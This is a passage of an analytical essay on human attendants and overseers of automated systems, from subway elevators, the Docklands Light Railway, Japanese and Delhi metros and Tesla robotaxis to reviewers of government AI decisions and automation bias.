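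There seems to be no public record of a later ruling on the disability claim, hearings on the cuts, or the removal of the attendants' posts. It is therefore uncertain whether attendants still ride these elevators in 2026.

The dispute fits both explanations for why such posts survive. The attendants were still there decades after most New Yorkers got used to automatic elevators, and the union needed a campaign in 2018 and a lawsuit in 2023 to keep them. The posts also gave injured workers a job they could physically do. "They're basically trying to put my membership out to pasture," a union spokesman said in 2023. But these stations are unusually deep, riders need an elevator to get in or out of most of them, and residents opposed the cuts in 2007. The union would probably have found it harder to defend an attendant in an ordinary two-storey station.

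### Whether the staffed elevators were safer

Neither the MTA nor the union appears to have published evidence that the staffed elevators had less crime, fewer injuries or quicker rescues than the unstaffed ones. The union spoke mostly of a sense of safety, which an attendant can provide without changing the number of incidents. In the rent cases, Judges Breitel and Aurelio concluded from each building's size, character and location that it would lack adequate protection without lobby staff, but neither opinion mentions a break-in.

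The subway stations offered an unusually good opportunity to test whether attendants made riders safer, because staffed and unstaffed elevators served the same platforms at the same hours. The MTA could have counted incidents per thousand rides in each. But riders who feel vulnerable may wait for the staffed car, which would make it look more dangerous if they really are more likely to be attacked or fall ill. A thief might choose the car without an attendant, which would make the staffed car look safer even if the station as a whole was not. Removing attendants from only some stations for a few months would give a clearer answer, but with five stations and few serious incidents, it could take years to detect anything except a large effect.

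## What the attendant on London's Docklands Light Railway can do

Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway (DLR) have driven themselves since the railway opened in 1987, and every train carries an attendant, formerly called a "train captain" and now a "passenger service agent". On an ordinary trip, the train does not leave a station until the attendant has closed the doors. The subway elevators in upper Manhattan, by contrast, ran the same way with or without an attendant.

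### What each grade of automation leaves to the person aboard

*Automated Metros* (Klemenz and Norrenbrock, 2014) describes five grades of automation under the European standard EN 62290. With each successive grade, the automatic system does more of the driver's work.

| Grade | What the system does | What the person aboard must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A driver keeps the train on a safe route, at a safe speed and distance, by looking ahead |
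| 1 | Keeps the route safe and the trains apart | A driver accelerates, brakes, watches the track, supervises boarding and handles emergencies |
| 2 | Also accelerates and brakes | A driver watches the track, supervises boarding and handles emergencies |
| 3 | Also runs the train without anyone watching the track | An attendant supervises boarding, monitors the train and handles emergencies |
| 4 | Also supervises boarding and monitors the train | Nothing; the system or the control centre handles emergencies |

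The grades of automation describe which tasks staff must do, and some lines carry staff even though their trains can run without them. The DLR fits grade 3, so the attendant's authority depends mainly on what they control at the doors and what they can do when something fails.

Klemenz and Norrenbrock, who worked for a railway consultancy and favoured unattended trains, thought an attendant would not make the system itself safer. But they conceded that an attendant could make passengers significantly safer in an emergency by informing them and leading an evacuation.

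### A normal stop

The railway's own report, *Door closure warning sounds on the Docklands Light Railway* (2018), explains what happens at an ordinary station:

1. The train stops automatically. If it is in the right place, the system enables the doors on the platform side, and passengers open them with buttons.
2. A chime sounds when the signalling system is ready for the train to leave. This normally happens at the end of the scheduled stop, or sooner if the train is late.
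3. The attendant, at a panel beside one of the doors, checks that the platform edge is clear and closes all the other doors. The attendant's own door stays open so that the attendant can keep looking along the train.
4. The attendant closes the last door. Once the system detects that every door is shut, the train leaves automatically.

The attendant gives no separate signal for the train to leave when working from a door panel. At the driving desk at the front, the attendant must also press a button marked "Start".

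The computer sets the earliest time a train can leave, but the attendant can hold it longer. The computer also controls the train's speed and its distance from other trains. Controllers at the control centre oversee the whole railway and can hold a train at a station or send it off to keep the service on time.

The attendant is in the loop at each departure, like the operator with the starting lever in Otis's 1925 elevator. A weekend timetable in 2018 allowed about 28 minutes for a trip serving 19 platforms, so the attendant had to close the doors roughly every 90 seconds, which left little time for attention to wander.

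Between stations, an attendant checking tickets in the middle of the train can't see the track ahead. Controllers sometimes ask the attendant to ride at the driving desk, which has an emergency stop button, and look out for obstructions.

### How much the attendant's control of the doors matters

In 2018 the railway ran two trials that happened to weaken the attendant's control of the doors. British accessibility rules require at least three seconds of warning sound before train doors start to close, but DLR doors start closing as soon as the attendant presses the button. The railway tried a three-second warning over one weekend and a one-second warning over another. In both trials, once the attendant had pressed the button, nothing could stop the doors from closing when the warning ended.

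Observers on the platforms counted how many passengers ran for trains and how many the doors struck or trapped.

| Weekend | Ran for a train | Struck or trapped |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 373 | 0 |
| Three-second warning | 357 | 16 |
| One-second warning | 449 | 12 |

Security footage from Cutty Sark station shows a likely cause of the 16 incidents on the three-second weekend. An attendant started the closing sequence, saw a woman and a man approaching and pressed a button to make the doors available again. The attendant had the information and skill to keep the doors from closing on them, but the button no longer worked in time, and the doors caught the woman and the man's bag. Extra rushing does not explain the incidents, because passengers did not run more often that weekend.

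The trials were small, and the railway was using them to support its request for an exemption from the rules. The one-second trial coincided with a football match that drew 50,000 people, and most attendants who worked that weekend noticed no effect on safety. Still, the results support the attendants' complaint that they had lost control at the moment they needed it.

An attendant can also have full control of the doors without being able to see them. On 6 February 2017 a train leaving Bank station pulled the coat off a passenger, who was distressed but unhurt. *Dangerous train door incident at Bank station on the Docklands Light Railway* (2017), by the government's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, reports that the doors had closed on the coat's drawstring. Their sensors could detect a steel ruler one millimetre thick, but not something thin and flexible. Only a person looking along the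 train was likely to notice the drawstring.

The attendant was at the front desk because they had mistakenly concluded that the train had a fault. From there they relied on a camera that pointed the wrong way and did not show the leading door. The train left four seconds after the door trapped the drawstring.

Staff had reported the poor view three months earlier. A technician reset the monitor but was not allowed to move the camera, which belonged to London Underground. The operator's records then showed the fault as closed, although the picture still did not show the door. After the incident, the operator told attendants to close the doors at Bank only from the door panels, where they could see along the train for themselves.

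### The train that left without its attendant

At about 9:45 a.m. on 30 October 2007, a train left West India Quay for Westferry with passengers aboard but no attendant. Londonist (2007), a website about the city, published a passenger's account and, a couple of days later, the railway's statement. The passenger wrote that the attendant had closed the doors while standing on the platform, though someone inside a train may not see where an attendant is when she presses the button. Wherever she was, the train could leave without her because the system only required the doors to be closed.

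At Westferry the train stopped at the platform and passengers could get off. It had travelled there without an attendant, but it waited about ten minutes, by the passenger's estimate, for one to arrive before it left. Controllers either could not close the doors remotely or did not want to without someone checking the platform edge.

The railway said that passengers had been safe throughout because the control centre could take control of any train between stations. The passenger asked what would have happened if the train had broken down on the viaduct. Sixteen months later, a signalling fault stopped another train between the same two stations, and an attendant had to drive it.

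### Driving by hand

An attendant who needs to drive opens a desk at the front of the train and uses a joystick. In the safer of the two manual modes, the automatic protection still works and applies the brakes if the attendant drives too fast or tries to leave before the system has set a route.

The other mode, emergency shunt, is for when the signalling has failed. The train can go no faster than 20 km/h and has little automatic protection, so the attendant may use this mode only with a controller's permission. The attendant, who was working at grade 3 a minute earlier, must then look out for danger much like a driver at grade 0.

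On 10 March 2009, a train running in this mode with 80 passengers aboard derailed just outside West India Quay. Nobody was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India Quay station* (2010) reconstructs the accident almost second by second.

Faulty signalling equipment had made the train brake automatically about 68 metres before a set of points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. The points were set correctly. A controller radioed the attendant, gave permission to drive the train manually into the station, and asked the attendant to check the points and the signal that showed their position.

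Under the operator's procedure, the controller should first have locked the points. The controller assumed that the train was already on the section of track that included the points, where its presence would have stopped them from moving. Another train had stopped there earlier that morning, and the points had not moved. This time the train was one section further back. The controller's screen could have shown this, but the controller had turned that part of the display off.

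The switch to manual driving also cancelled the automatic route that had been holding the points in place. As the train began to move, the computer system set the points for the other track. The signal beside the line should have changed from a white arrow to a red bar, but a corroded pin kept the red lamp from lighting, so the signal went dark. The attendant had learned to treat a dark signal as red, but drove past it and then over the points.

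The attendant drove the train and was the last person able to prevent the derailment. The controller gave permission for the movement and could lock the points, but the computer could still move any points the controller had left unlocked.

### What the attendant could see in 2009

The attendant had real authority and could stop the train using only the joystick. The investigators found that someone at the desk could see which way the points lay from about 46 metres, and that a train at this speed could stop well within that distance. The attendant had been in the job for a year, had driven in emergency shunt mode about once a day on average, and knew the rule about dark signals.

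However, the attendant had poor information. The signal was low and dull in colour, and it stood on the outside of a tight bend, where drivers tend to look across the curve towards the platform. Training had also focused more on points where one track divides than on points where two tracks join, as they did here. The investigators never established why the attendant missed the position of the rails. Someone with all four parts of authority can still fail to notice a danger without being a figurehead.

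The controller had more power over the railway than the attendant but a worse view of the train. The controller's screen could show the position of the points several seconds late, and the controller was giving radio instructions to staff on another stopped train. After noticing the mistake, the controller had to end that call and start a new one. The order to stop reached the attendant as the train derailed.

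The control system also produced far more alarms than anyone could use, recording 1,500 in roughly the hour before the derailment, 520 of them high priority. The controller had set the screen to show only high-priority alarms about trains, which left out alarms about unlit signals.

Following the procedure would have prevented this derailment, but it was not always enough. On 23 April 2009 a controller did lock the same points for a train that an attendant was driving by hand. The software cancelled the lock when the train crossed a boundary between two sections of the control system, and the points moved. The controller noticed and cut the power to the track, which stopped the train in time. Neither the railway's owner nor its operator had understood that the software could cancel a lock in this way.

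Stopping one train does not always prevent an accident. In April 1991 an attendant driving by hand stopped 6.7 metres before a set of points because they were set for another train. That train was running automatically and hit the stationary one at 9 km/h. The railway has since changed its signalling system, but the attendant's authority has a similar limit today, because an attendant can stop only the train they are on.

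The investigators recommended making the signals easier for attendants to see. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Recommendation(s) Status* lists the recommendation as implemented by the end of 2015.

### Information, assistance and tickets

In 2015 a strike closed most of the DLR, 28 years after it began running driverless trains. The trains still needed someone to work the doors, as the Empire State Building's elevators did in 1945. The DLR clearly needs attendants to run its timetable. In the three-second door trial, adding one train to the weekend service required three more attendants. The strike alone doesn't show which workers the railway needs, since controllers and other staff may also walk out.

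The railway described a much smaller job in its 2007 statement about the train that left without its attendant. It said attendants were aboard "to provide information, assistance and to carry out revenue duties", and did not mention the doors or driving.

By contrast, the Docklands Light Railway's *RVAR 2010* (2023), an application for exemption from the accessibility rules, describes closing the doors as a "safety-critical activity" that depends on the attendant's judgment. The descriptions differ because the railway wanted to reassure people in 2007 that a train without an attendant was safe, while in 2023 it wanted to show that an attendant protected passengers better than a warning sound would. The accident reports support the 2023 description. The 2007 description accurately reflects how attendants spend some of their time but leaves out their power over the train.

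According to the application, 41 of the 45 stations have no staff, so the attendant may be the only employee a passenger can ask for help. Because the train drives itself, the attendant can walk through it, help passengers, check tickets, and hold the doors for someone who needs longer to board.

KeolisAmey Docklands' job advertisement *Passenger Service Agent* (2024) lists "operating the train to schedule" alongside customer care and dealing with equipment failures, serious accidents, and drunk or ill passengers. New attendants train for 16 weeks and then spend a week shadowing a colleague. An earlier version of the advertisement, which DNCharingX (2022) copied to a rail forum in *DLR Passenger Service Agent (29/01/2022)*, gave 12 weeks of training. Either length suggests that the job involves more than checking tickets.

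The operator also has financial reasons to care about tickets, since TfL's *KeolisAmey retains the franchise to operate the DLR* announced new incentives for it to reduce fare evasion. The railway workers' union says in RMT London Calling's *Docklands Light Railway* that the company has set attendants a target of 600 "reads", or ticket scans, a week when they are on revenue duties. The union asked for an assurance that nobody would be disciplined over the target and says it got no reply.

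Six hundred scans in a 40-hour week would average one every four minutes, and the attendant also has to close the doors every 90 seconds. The attendant needs to know that missing a scan will have less serious consequences than missing a check of the platform edge. Managers can easily count scans, but a careful look along the train leaves no record unless something goes wrong.

New trains may take over part of that check. Their doors have sensitive edges designed to be more likely to detect trapped objects, which could help in a case like the drawstring at Bank. Attendants remain aboard for now. Greenwich Wire's *New DLR trains taken out of service to fix faulty brakes* (2025) reported that the railway had withdrawn the new trains while engineers investigated, and that a member of staff on every DLR train could still take charge if needed.

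## Attendants on trains and cars that can run without them

On London's Docklands Light Railway, someone aboard has to close the doors before the train can leave. Some other metros carry attendants on trains that close their own doors. The Community of Metros, a group of urban railways that compare their costs and methods, calls this arrangement "Attended GoA4", where GoA4 is grade 4, the highest grade of automation.

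Researchers at Imperial College London's Railway and Transport Strategy Centre found that some metros put attendants on every train of lines that can run without them, for reasons unrelated to running the train, such as customer service. Their summary does not include a count of these lines. In 2016 the centre also studied 15 metros that had planned or run automated lines. According to Community of Metros' *Research*, metros may put staff aboard after the testing period to respond quickly if service is unstable and to help passengers. Unattended lines were generally more reliable than conventional ones, but incidents on them could be harder to manage.

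Metros that keep attendants give up part of the saving they automated for. Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, used questionnaires and interviews to study 23 lines. The results suggested that unattended trains could cut staff numbers by 30% to 70%, though wage bills fell by less where the remaining staff earned more. Unattended lines cost more to build, and two metros estimated the return on the investment at 10% to 15%. Two estimates are too few to establish a typical return, but keeping an attendant on every train would clearly reduce it.

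### Delhi's temporary attendants

Delhi's Magenta Line began running trains without drivers in December 2020, with five of its 26 trains on the first day. Some passengers were excited and others apprehensive, according to an Indian Express report reproduced on Hardeep Singh Puri's website. When the Pink Line followed in November 2021, the metro corporation said it would initially keep a train operator aboard "to instil a sense of confidence and assistance", Railway Gazette reported.

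The corporation said it kept staff on the trains for reassurance, but it needed approval from the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety for each stage of removing them. According to Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Now Fully Driverless*, the first stage began in May 2024 with the removal of the doors between the cab and the passengers. Business Today (2024) reported that by July all 29 trains were running without driver's cabs, and only every third or fourth train had an attendant. Construction World's *Delhi Metro's Magenta Line Fully Driverless; Pink Line Next in Months* dates the end of the staff withdrawal to May 2025, almost four and a half years after the first driverless trip.

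While the trains still had cabs, the operators could presumably drive them by hand, though the corporation's announcements do not mention anyone having to. Much of the power over the trains was in the control centre. *Driverless Metro Trains begin their journey in Delhi Metro's longest corridor*, by JICA, the Japanese aid agency that helped pay for the metro, reports that the centre can start, stop and brake trains remotely and operate their doors.

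Keeping an attendant on one train for 20 hours a day to reassure passengers takes 140 hours of work a week, or about three and a half full-time jobs. If all 29 trains ran all day, staffing every one would take roughly 100 people, while staffing every third or fourth would take 25 to 35. The corporation could therefore save most of the wages and still have some attendants for passengers to see.

The gradual withdrawal fits the idea that riders need an attendant only until they get used to a machine. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study based on more than 30 industry interviews, found that visible staff reassure passengers, especially when a line is new. RATP Dev runs automated metros and has an interest in presenting public doubts as temporary. A safety regulator might also want several years of reliable running before letting staff go, so Delhi's timetable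 cannot show whether the time was needed to reassure passengers or to satisfy engineers.

### Osaka and Yokohama after their accidents

On 5 October 1993 an automatic train on Osaka's New Tram line hit the buffer at the end of the track, injuring more than 200 people. The line reopened the next month with attendants aboard, while the automatic system continued to drive the trains. The attendants stayed until February 2000. These dates appear in *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会* (MLIT, 2019), the papers of a Japanese transport ministry panel on preventing accidents on unattended railways.

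The ministry's list does not record who asked for the attendants, whether they could stop a train, or whether any ever did. It does show that Osaka had been cautious before the accident. The line opened in 1981 but did not run unattended until 1991. Kobe's Port Island line, also opened in 1981, began running unattended after 18 months, and Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line after almost five years. Two Tokyo lines that opened in 1995 and 2008 ran unattended from the start, perhaps because the technology had by then worked reliably elsewhere.

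On the evening of 1 June 2019, a five-car train on Yokohama's line set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus with 25 passengers and no staff aboard. It travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffer at 25 km/h, injuring 17 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a broken wire. Two wires, one for each direction, carried the direction of travel to the motors. When neither carried a signal, the motor controller kept the direction of the previous trip. The station equipment relied on a different circuit, which showed the correct direction, so it sent the train off and the control centre received no alarm.

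Kiyoshi Umehara, a railway journalist interviewed for grape Japan, argued that a driver would have noticed at once and stopped the train. This is plausible, since the train took about eight seconds to reach the buffer. If it accelerated steadily and could brake as quickly as it accelerated, someone had to brake within about 5.7 seconds, when the train was halfway to the buffer, or slightly sooner because brakes take a moment to act. A driver at the controls could have done this, but an attendant helping a passenger in the middle of the train might have noticed too late or been too far from a brake.

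The investigators also found that the makers had adopted the controller's memory function from ordinary railway vehicles without sufficiently studying how safety differs when nobody is driving. On an ordinary train, a driver would be there to notice it going the wrong way, but nobody had listed the driver as a safeguard when the designers removed the role.

The line reopened on 4 June with automatic driving off, though the system that enforces speed limits stayed on. Drivers had full control and used it on every trip. They could run only about 60% of the usual number of trains, according to The Japan Times (2019), and the company's president said the line had to reopen quickly because buses could not replace it for long. The company therefore brought drivers back to keep trains running while engineers repaired the automatic system, regardless of whether passengers found them comforting.

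Engineers then changed the software so that the motors would work only with a valid direction signal and the emergency brake would stop a train that moved without one. Ministry officials attended overnight tests in late August 2019 to prepare for automatic running, and the board's 2021 report again describes the line as unmanned.

Japan's other unattended railways responded by putting people on platforms instead of trains. On 3 June the ministry told their operators to watch trains carefully where they turn back. Operators posted watchers at starting stations, but could withdraw them after the panel confirmed on 14 June that their trains would not move with the same wire broken, according to MLIT's summary of the panel's first meeting (2019). Controllers kept a closer watch on departures until the panel had looked for other causes. The platform watchers had a specific danger to look for,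 and their job ended when engineers ruled it out, unlike that of Osaka's attendants, who stayed for more than six years.

The word "unmanned" can hide the difference between these arrangements. MLIT's interim report (2019) says that the panel's remit of unmanned railways included lines whose trains carry only an attendant. One was the Disney Resort Line near Tokyo, whose trains have no driver but always have a guide aboard.

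### Staff in stations instead of trains

Barcelona's metro put its staff in the stations. In 2004 it began replacing fixed jobs with multifunctional ones, in which one employee might both help passengers and carry out operational tasks. Line 9, its first unattended line, opened in 2009. Imperial College London's *The Operator's Story* (2017) reports that the metro's managers had worried about how people would see a line with no staff aboard, but that the public quickly accepted it. This account comes mainly from interviews with the managers.

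Passengers may find station staff easier to reach than an employee somewhere on a long train. Barron (2018), in *Use of Multi-Functional Staff in Metro Systems Across the World*, found that several European metros had fewer employees after adopting multi-functional roles, yet passengers could contact staff more easily and were more satisfied. But much of the improvement came from moving staff out of ticket offices and booths, so it does not show how passengers would respond if staff were removed from trains.

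Knightley and Avis (2024), in *Automated Passenger Services*, listed 66 things that British drivers of buses, coaches and hire cars do besides driving, and judged that 21 would be difficult or impossible to provide with no staff aboard. These included recognising a medical emergency, helping people in and out with mobility aids, and being a friendly face. Metros avoid some of these problems with level platforms and frequent stops, but without an attendant, passengers have no staff with them between stations. If a passenger collapses in a tunnel, an employee at the next station cannot help until the train arrives or somebody raises the alarm.

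According to WTOP's *Even more automation could be coming to Metro* (2025), Washington's metro presented a plan in 2025 to move train operators out of the cab and make them train attendants, and to install screen doors along the platforms to stop people falling or jumping onto the tracks. Current operators would no longer drive, but they would not necessarily lose their jobs.

### The person in a self-driving car

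Employees also ride in automated road vehicles, where they can have much less time to act after a mistake. Toyota ran small automated buses in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics in August 2021. According to Furuno's *When will self-driving buses (service cars) be put to "full-scale" practical use?* (2021), one bus detected a person at a junction and stopped. The operator aboard set it moving again, and it hit a visually impaired athlete who was crossing.

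That operator had real power over the bus, and used it to restart the bus after the automatic system had stopped it for a good reason. Toyota responded by giving its operators control over the bus's speed and adding a second employee to watch for pedestrians, according to Technology Magazine's *Toyota restarts driverless vehicles after accident*. It also increased the number of guides at busy crossings from six to 20. The additional staff improved the chance that someone would see a pedestrian, which giving operators more power could not have done alone.

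Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten cars. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* reports that an employee sat in the front passenger seat on every ride. These safety monitors had a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Andrew Hawkins of The Verge. EVMagz, a small electric-vehicle publication, describes on-screen controls that let the monitors intervene if a crash seemed imminent.

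A monitor in the front passenger seat can see the road as well as a driver can, but has no steering wheel or pedals. For each extra second the monitor takes to reach a button or screen, the car travels about 18 metres at 40 miles an hour and 29 metres at 65. When Tesla extended its robotaxi service to highways, it moved the monitor to the driver's seat, a change EVMagz attributes to the higher speeds and shorter time to react. The move suggests that the monitor was more useful within reach of the ordinary controls.

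The news site Electrek described the original arrangement as Tesla's consumer driver-assistance system with the supervising driver moved one seat over. By this account, Tesla gave up some of the supervisor's control to have an empty driver's seat. Elevator owners in the 1950s kept an operator at the panel so that an automatic car would look attended. Tesla, by contrast, wanted customers and investors to see a car that drove itself. The monitor's seat was therefore a poor guide to how much supervision the car still needed.

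The safety record of Tesla's robotaxi service with monitors aboard was not reassuring. In early 2026 Fred Lambert of Electrek counted five more crashes in a month and put the crash rate at four times that of human drivers. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) repeats these figures. The fleet was small, and the comparison depends on how many minor crashes human drivers never report. The totals also do not show how many crashes the monitors prevented, or how many they could have prevented from a driver's seat.

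The law explains some of the difference between cities. In California, Tesla has had to keep a human behind the wheel because the state treats its software as driver assistance, which needs constant supervision. Those drivers can steer and brake at any time. Texas has allowed automated cars to drive with nobody aboard since 2017, though a law signed in 2025 added a requirement for state authorisation. Tesla therefore had monitors in its Austin cars largely by choice.

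Tesla began removing the monitors from its cars on January 22, 2026. InsideEVs (2026) reported the first public rides in Austin with only passengers in the car, while the service around San Francisco kept its drivers. Only a few cars ran without monitors at first, but Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in a post quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that their share would grow. Cars with monitors would operate alongside them. One early passenger filmed a second car following the driverless one, apparently to check on it.

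Patricia Miller reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi Revolution* (2026) that Tesla ran cars without monitors across the Austin area from June 3. *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Basenor, says that the whole Austin fleet ran without them by June 22. If so, the monitors lasted a year at most, compared with more than four years for Delhi's attendants and six for Osaka's.

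### Remote staff

A car with nobody in the front may still depend on people. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has no monitors in the cars of its commercial service. It says a car can request help from remote employees when it cannot interpret a scene. They can answer a question or suggest a path, but the car still drives itself. If a lorry is blocking the lane, a remote employee's answer may determine which way the car goes around it, while a monitor in the passenger seat might sit through the same trip without touching anything.

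Train controllers can have still more influence. Staff at Delhi's control centre can do nearly everything a driver can, for any train on the line. A train without a cab still has a person in charge, but that person is not on board.

Distance limits what remote staff can do with this power. In Yokohama, two controllers were watching screens when the train set off backwards. They saw no sign of trouble until its emergency brake came on as it hit the buffer. They learned what had happened from station staff and from a passenger who used the call button on board. They then stopped every other train on the line, which no attendant on the damaged train could have done. Station staff boarded the damaged train about three minutes after the crash and began to help the injured.

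The controllers could do more to protect the other trains than to save the first. An attendant at a brake might have had a better chance of saving the first train but less ability to protect the others. The French passengers' doubts about remote supervisors are therefore reasonable for sudden failures, but less so for problems that develop slowly or affect a whole line.

### Which kind of role each person had

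The table sorts the people aboard by what would have been missing without them, and sets their power over the machine beside it.

| Person aboard | Kind of role | Power over the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama driver, 2019 | Needed to run the train | Full control, within automatic speed limits |
| Tesla driver in California | Needed by law to run the service | Steering and brakes |
| Toyota bus operator, 2021 | Needed to restart the bus after a stop | Restarting it and, after the accident, its speed |
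| Delhi operator or attendant, 2020–25 | Reassuring and helping passengers | Probably manual driving until the cabs went |
| Disney Resort Line guide | Guiding passengers | Unclear |
| Tesla monitor in Austin, 2025–26 | Watching | Stopping the car |
| Osaka attendant, 1993–2000 | Probably watching | Unclear |

Tesla's monitors came closest to pure overseers, since their main job was to watch the car and stop it if necessary. Their authority depended on the car's speed. A stop button may be enough in slow traffic, but on a highway the monitor in the passenger seat would have had too little time to use it. It is unclear how Tesla treated a monitor who stopped a car without good reason.

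None of these people was clearly a figurehead. Delhi's attendants would not become figureheads just by losing the cab, because the corporation had openly kept them to reassure and assist passengers. Osaka's attendants are the most doubtful case. They returned after the automatic system had injured more than 200 people, so passengers could easily have taken them for a safeguard against another failure. They were a safeguard if they had a brake within reach and knew when to use it. If they could only ride along, and the operator let passengers believe they could do more, they were figureheads for six years.

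## How people who review AI decisions lose the power to change them

Attendants on trains and in cars can at least watch the machine move, but a person who reviews AI decisions in an office may see only a score and a file about someone they will never meet. Governments still rely on these reviewers to catch the software's mistakes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 law journal article by Ben Green, covers 41 laws, bills, court rulings, guidance papers and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

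Green then compared what these documents require of people with research on what people can do. Most of the studies found that people were bad at telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, so they accepted wrong advice and rejected sound advice. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overruled risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing.

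Green concluded that people cannot reliably do the work these policies give them. The conclusion is based on studies of pilots, police officers, judges and laboratory volunteers, who worked under very different conditions. Most of the studies predate today's AI systems. Green also mentions an exception, a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many wrong scores.

### One case at a review desk

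Suppose a city pays rent support to low-income households. Software reads each application and scores from 0 to 100 the risk that the household does not qualify. If the score is above 70, the software recommends refusal. The city sends no letter until a reviewer confirms or changes the recommendation, so the reviewer is involved in every case.

One applicant, a cleaner, scores 84. Her employer had issued a corrected pay slip for March, and the software counted both versions, which put her income over the limit. Both slips are in her 14-page file, where a careful reader could find the mistake.

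Her file is one of 400 that reach the reviewer that day. Working eight hours without a break, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each file. If opening the file and recording the decision take 20 seconds, the reviewer has 52 seconds to read it, or less than four seconds a page. The reviewer knows that nobody earns March's wages twice, but will notice the problem only by looking at the right two pages.

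The reviewer also sees the score before the evidence. The screen opens with a red 84 and the word "refuse", and the file is one click away. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists this effect, called anchoring, among the obstacles to oversight. A reviewer who has just seen the 84 may assume that a thick stack of pay slips confirms a high income, without adding them up.

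Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the reviewer passes an ineligible household with a score of 12. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the reviewer refuses the cleaner. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies that link the bias to complex tasks and time pressure.

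Some people do the opposite and disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, which is known as algorithm aversion. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft, where someone could in principle find the right answer. They have mostly studied aversion in forecasting, where even the best prediction will sometimes be wrong.

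The reviewer might still wonder why the cleaner scored 84, but the screen doesn't show why. To test the score, reviewers have to work out the cleaner's income from the file, which is the work the software was supposed to spare them. If the screen showed the software's income figure, the reviewer could compare it with the cleaner's pay slips in a few seconds.

Explanations do not always help, though. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the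 algorithm and several rounds of practice.

Suppose the reviewer does notice the second pay slip and is fairly sure the software is wrong. Agreeing takes one click, but disagreeing requires a written justification that takes five minutes, about the time allowed for four other cases. The manager gets a daily count of the files each reviewer has closed.

The reviewer is also easier to blame for a wrong override than for a wrong refusal. If the refusal is wrong, the cleaner may never appeal, and if she does, the record will show that the reviewer followed the recommendation. If an override is wrong, the city has paid a household that did not qualify, and the record shows that the reviewer made that decision. Even a conscientious reviewer might therefore let the refusal stand. Spatola similarly argues that time pressure, productivity targets and hierarchy in public offices can make it rational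 for an official to rely on the machine.

### Errors corrected and errors added

If 5% of the 400 daily recommendations are wrong, the reviewer receives 20 errors a day. A reviewer who spots 30% of them finds six. If the difficulty of disagreeing leads the reviewer to act on only half of those, the city corrects three errors and sends out the other 17 with the reviewer's approval.

The number of errors a reviewer corrects is the total number of errors, times the share spotted, times the share of those acted on, or 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3. Doubling either share doubles the result, but each limits what raising the other can achieve. A reviewer with complete freedom to overrule would still correct only the six errors they had spotted, while one who spotted all 20 but acted on half would correct ten.

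Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose this reviewer wrongly doubts 2% of the 380 correct recommendations, an average of 7.6 a day, and is as likely to act on a mistaken doubt as on a justified one. The table shows the average daily result for different levels of detection and freedom to overrule.

| Errors spotted | Doubts acted on | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left | Override rate |
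|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.8 | 1.7% |
| 60% | 50% | 6.0 | 3.8 | 17.8 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 90% | 5.4 | 6.8 | 21.4 | 3.1% |
| 60% | 90% | 10.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 | 4.4% |

The reviewer in the first row leaves slightly more errors than the software would have made alone. Giving that reviewer more freedom makes the result worse, because more than half of the reviewer's doubts are mistaken. Better detection helps immediately, and after that more freedom helps too. This may explain why Green found that so many people who could overrule an algorithm used that power badly.

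Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one in this example, so the reviewer's overrides will do more harm than good unless the share of errors they spot is more than 19 times the share of correct recommendations they doubt. More time would probably improve both figures. Halving the caseload would give the reviewer 144 seconds for each file, but the city would have to pay twice as many reviewers.

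### Professionals who followed biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who make similar decisions for a living. The researchers compared how these professionals treated advice from a generic AI, which discriminated, and from an AI programmed to be fair.

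The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, because a reviewer who agrees with discriminatory advice will approve it just as one who fails to notice the discrimination will. The professionals' choices reflected their own preferences as much with an AI as without one, which suggests that they had not simply left the decision to the AI. The European Commission wanted to know whether unfair use of AI comes from bad intentions, which may call for restrictions, or from well-meaning people who need help.

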